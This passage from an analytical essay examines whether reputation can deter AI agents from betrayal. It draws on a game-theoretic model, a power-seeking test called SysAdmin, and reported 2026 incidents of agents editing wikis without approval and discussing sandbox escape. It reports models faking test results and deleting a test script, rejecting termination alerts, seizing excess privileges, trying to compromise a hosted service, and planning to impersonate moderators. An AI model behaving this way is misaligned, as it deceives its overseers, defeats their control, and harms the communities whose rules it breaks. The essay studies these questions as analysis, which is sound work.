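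The speed of recovery therefore matters more than the price of a new account. An account may cost pennies, but its owner still has to win back customers. An agent could recover faster by building up its next identity while still trading under the current one.

A better reputation gives an agent more to lose, but it also gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues worked out which effect is stronger when reputation changes slowly. If the agent has put down no deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with its reputation when

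θ > f/(1 − β)

Here θ is the share of one round's business that the agent could steal, f is the fee it earns on each unit of business, and β is the discount factor. The right-hand side is the present value of earning that fee in this round and every later one.

Gatta and colleagues set θ to 0.7 and f to 0.06 in their simulations. With a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is then 0.6, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. With a discount factor of 0.95 it is 1.2, and a better reputation makes honesty more attractive. The effect reverses at a discount factor of about 0.914. A patient agent is therefore more likely to protect its reputation than one that expects its operator to replace it next month, which has little future business to lose.

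The model also suggests that a site deters cheating less by lowering a cheat's score than by making it start from nothing, because cheating is more profitable when the agent keeps some of its old standing. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats generally helps too, but it ties up money and makes honest work less profitable. Where identities can change hands, as under ERC-8004, an agent can also sell its reputation and leave the buyer to exploit it.

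All this describes a human or artificial trader who maximises long-run profit. It explains when betrayal would be rational, but Gatta and colleagues don't test whether real AI agents reason this way.

### Whether losing a reputation deters an agent

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation can't discipline language-model agents as developers currently build them. It works on people because they persist, remember what happened and suffer when others shun them. Hu and colleagues give four reasons why agents are different:

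- An agent is an assembly of a model, instructions, tools and memory. Its operator can replace any of these while the name and ratings stay the same.
- Its character can change with a new prompt or drift during a long conversation.
- The model doesn't learn from its experiences once training has ended, and its operator can edit or erase any separate memory.
- An operator can copy an agent, or delete it and start an identical one within seconds.

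The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have long disagreed about how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues think it is even harder to assign responsibility to agents, because they don't share one body.

A "virtual jail" illustrates the problem. An operator could write into an agent's instructions that it has served a punishment for misconduct. The agent may express regret and promise to do better, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the conversation.

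The first of the four reasons is the most convincing. Customers who read last year's ratings may be hiring completely different software. Hu and colleagues propose tying each identity to an exact configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They also want software to monitor agents continuously and restrict any that depart from their declared behaviour. They acknowledge that it is unclear how small a change should trigger a reset. An agent whose memory grows with every job might never keep a rating for long.

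The claim that sanctions can't work is less convincing. A bad rating can affect an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't suffer from it. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the agent only has to consider future profit, and its operator could tell it to do that. The operator also loses income when customers leave. Hu and colleagues reply that operators become harder to hold responsible as agents hire other agents, and that some agents may eventually have no owner. But they accept that today's commercial services have operators who can bear the consequences.

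Friedman and Resnick found that even when people can freely take new names, a community can keep most of the benefits of cooperation by making newcomers accept worse treatment until they establish a good reputation. Hu and colleagues also overstate this finding when they say Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses under those conditions.

If Hu and colleagues are right about memory and character, their argument also weakens the fourth step. An agent that forgets each conversation and changes with each prompt is poorly suited to saving its reputation for a two-year plan. Its operator can remember the plan, so the main danger would come from people who use agents. An agent with a lasting memory and stable goals could carry out such a plan itself, but it would also have long-term interests, so the threat of losing its reputation might restrain it.

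### Who can take the reputation away

The usual reply to the fifth step is that an online reputation counts only where it was earned and can be taken away. Stack Overflow points carry no weight on Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's administrators can block an account whatever its history. A program's maintainers can revoke a contributor's right to change its code. In many cases, people also decide who gets access to begin with. Wikipedia, for example, allows bots to edit only if their operators disclose them and the community approves them.

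Wikipedia's editors have already banned an AI agent, which then publicly complained about the ban. Its owner said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo, so the episode belongs with the cases in which people direct agents, even though it looks like an agent defending its standing. It also shows that nobody is obliged to restore an agent's access, however much it complains.

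How easily people can revoke an agent's access depends on where it works. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can withdraw their permissions itself. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so none can act alone on the whole system. In the third, agents use public infrastructure with no central authority. ERC-8004 is close to the third setting. A customer can ignore an agent with a bad record, but no administrator can ban it from every service that reads the registry.

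Revocation also works only after somebody notices the problem. Jia Tan needed the right to publish XZ Utils just long enough to release the backdoor, and withdrawing that right afterwards couldn't recall every copy. The threat of revocation therefore deters an agent that needs its access only once less than one that needs to keep it.

Standing isn't entirely local either, since Kai Gritun cited its merged changes in one project when it offered to work on another. Tying accounts to real people would make someone answerable for a betrayal, but it wouldn't undo the damage. Requiring a second person's approval, however good the first person's record is, is a better safeguard for actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a new version of widely used software. People can usually repair the harm from misuse of most other privileges, such as editing a post, so the fifth step fails for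 those.

### What models did in the SysAdmin test

Direct evidence about agents' own conduct is limited. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested how often AI models take more power than a task needs. They had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, look after a Linux computer in an isolated environment. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. For example, if a model was asked to create an account that could only read certain files, and it also gave itself unlimited access, that would count as power-seeking.

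The researchers used four versions of the test. The first added no pressure. In the second, they told the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In the third, they warned that they would review its work for shortcuts. The fourth combined the threat with the warning. They ran each version ten times with each model, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, judged all the results, including its own, and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those. After correction, the models' rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate, which before correction was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with no added pressure.

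Judging by its rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro was responsible for about 22 of the 40 confirmed cases. Azarm and colleagues think confusion explains some of them, because the model often began the next task on its list before anybody had assigned it. The rate of deliberate power-seeking may therefore be lower than the published rate.

It could also be higher, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared. If the judge was wrong about 1% of those tasks, it missed about 27 cases. To show that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs. But a model following such instructions is probably easier to catch than one seeking power quietly.

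The result also depends on what the researchers counted as power-seeking. In some runs they sent the model an alert, with the correct security code, telling it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to changed goals, although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight. The refusals may have been sensible caution, since the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages and anyone who learned the code could have sent one.

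SysAdmin didn't measure reputation, because the environment had no community whose trust a model could earn. The nearest equivalent was the model's pass rate, on which its survival supposedly depended in half the runs. When Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell below 70%, it went back to repair earlier failures and openly explained why. This is some evidence that sanctions can affect an agent, at least within one conversation.

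Other models faked their results. GPT-5 mini failed to build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling with a task for 15 turns. These cases are more relevant to reputation than the headline rate because they show models cheating to get a good score without being told to. But the score measured performance on tasks the researchers had assigned, and the models may have been trying only to finish those tasks, not to use the score for anything else.

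The test was also short. Ten tasks in one conversation give an agent little reason to build trust that would help it months later. Developers have since released more capable models, so the low rates are better evidence about routine work by these seven models than about what newer agents would do with more time.

### Agents on Wikimedia's sites and a German wiki

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said in a statement that AI agents, which it believes OpenAI operated, had edited its wikis. Nobody had sought the approval that bots need. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where editors practise, and none appeared on pages visible to general readers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), which quotes the statement at length. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation suspects the agents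 were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.

The agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. Their millions of automated requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had coordinated on its sites or stolen data. OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), an article for the news site The Record.

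If the Foundation has identified the operator correctly, this is evidence that agents broke a site's rules, apparently for purposes unrelated to the site. It isn't evidence that they wanted a reputation, since practice edits do little to impress other editors. The agents seem to have been looking for tools they could use without being trusted by anyone. An agent that can get access through a badly protected tool has little reason to spend two years earning enough trust to be given a password. Better security could change that by making it easier to get access by earning trust than by finding an unprotected tool.

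The agents that used a small German wiki as a message board weren't building reputations either. They posted under 3,700 names that they had given themselves, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. They made about 18,000 posts in total, or roughly five per name, whereas a reputation requires a long record under one name. Some posts discussed impersonating the site's moderators, which would have meant relying on the moderators' reputations. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents tried to keep going after the moderators began deleting their pages. The messages they left for one another partly substituted for the lasting memory that Hu and colleagues say agents lack.

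Neither the SysAdmin test nor these two incidents shows an agent gathering reputation for its own ends. The clearest examples of AI-run accounts gaining a reputation are the Reddit accounts, whose goal researchers chose, and Kai Gritun, whose instructions are not public. An agent that patiently built a reputation for its own ends would look like a good contributor, and investigators rarely have reason to examine good contributors. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.
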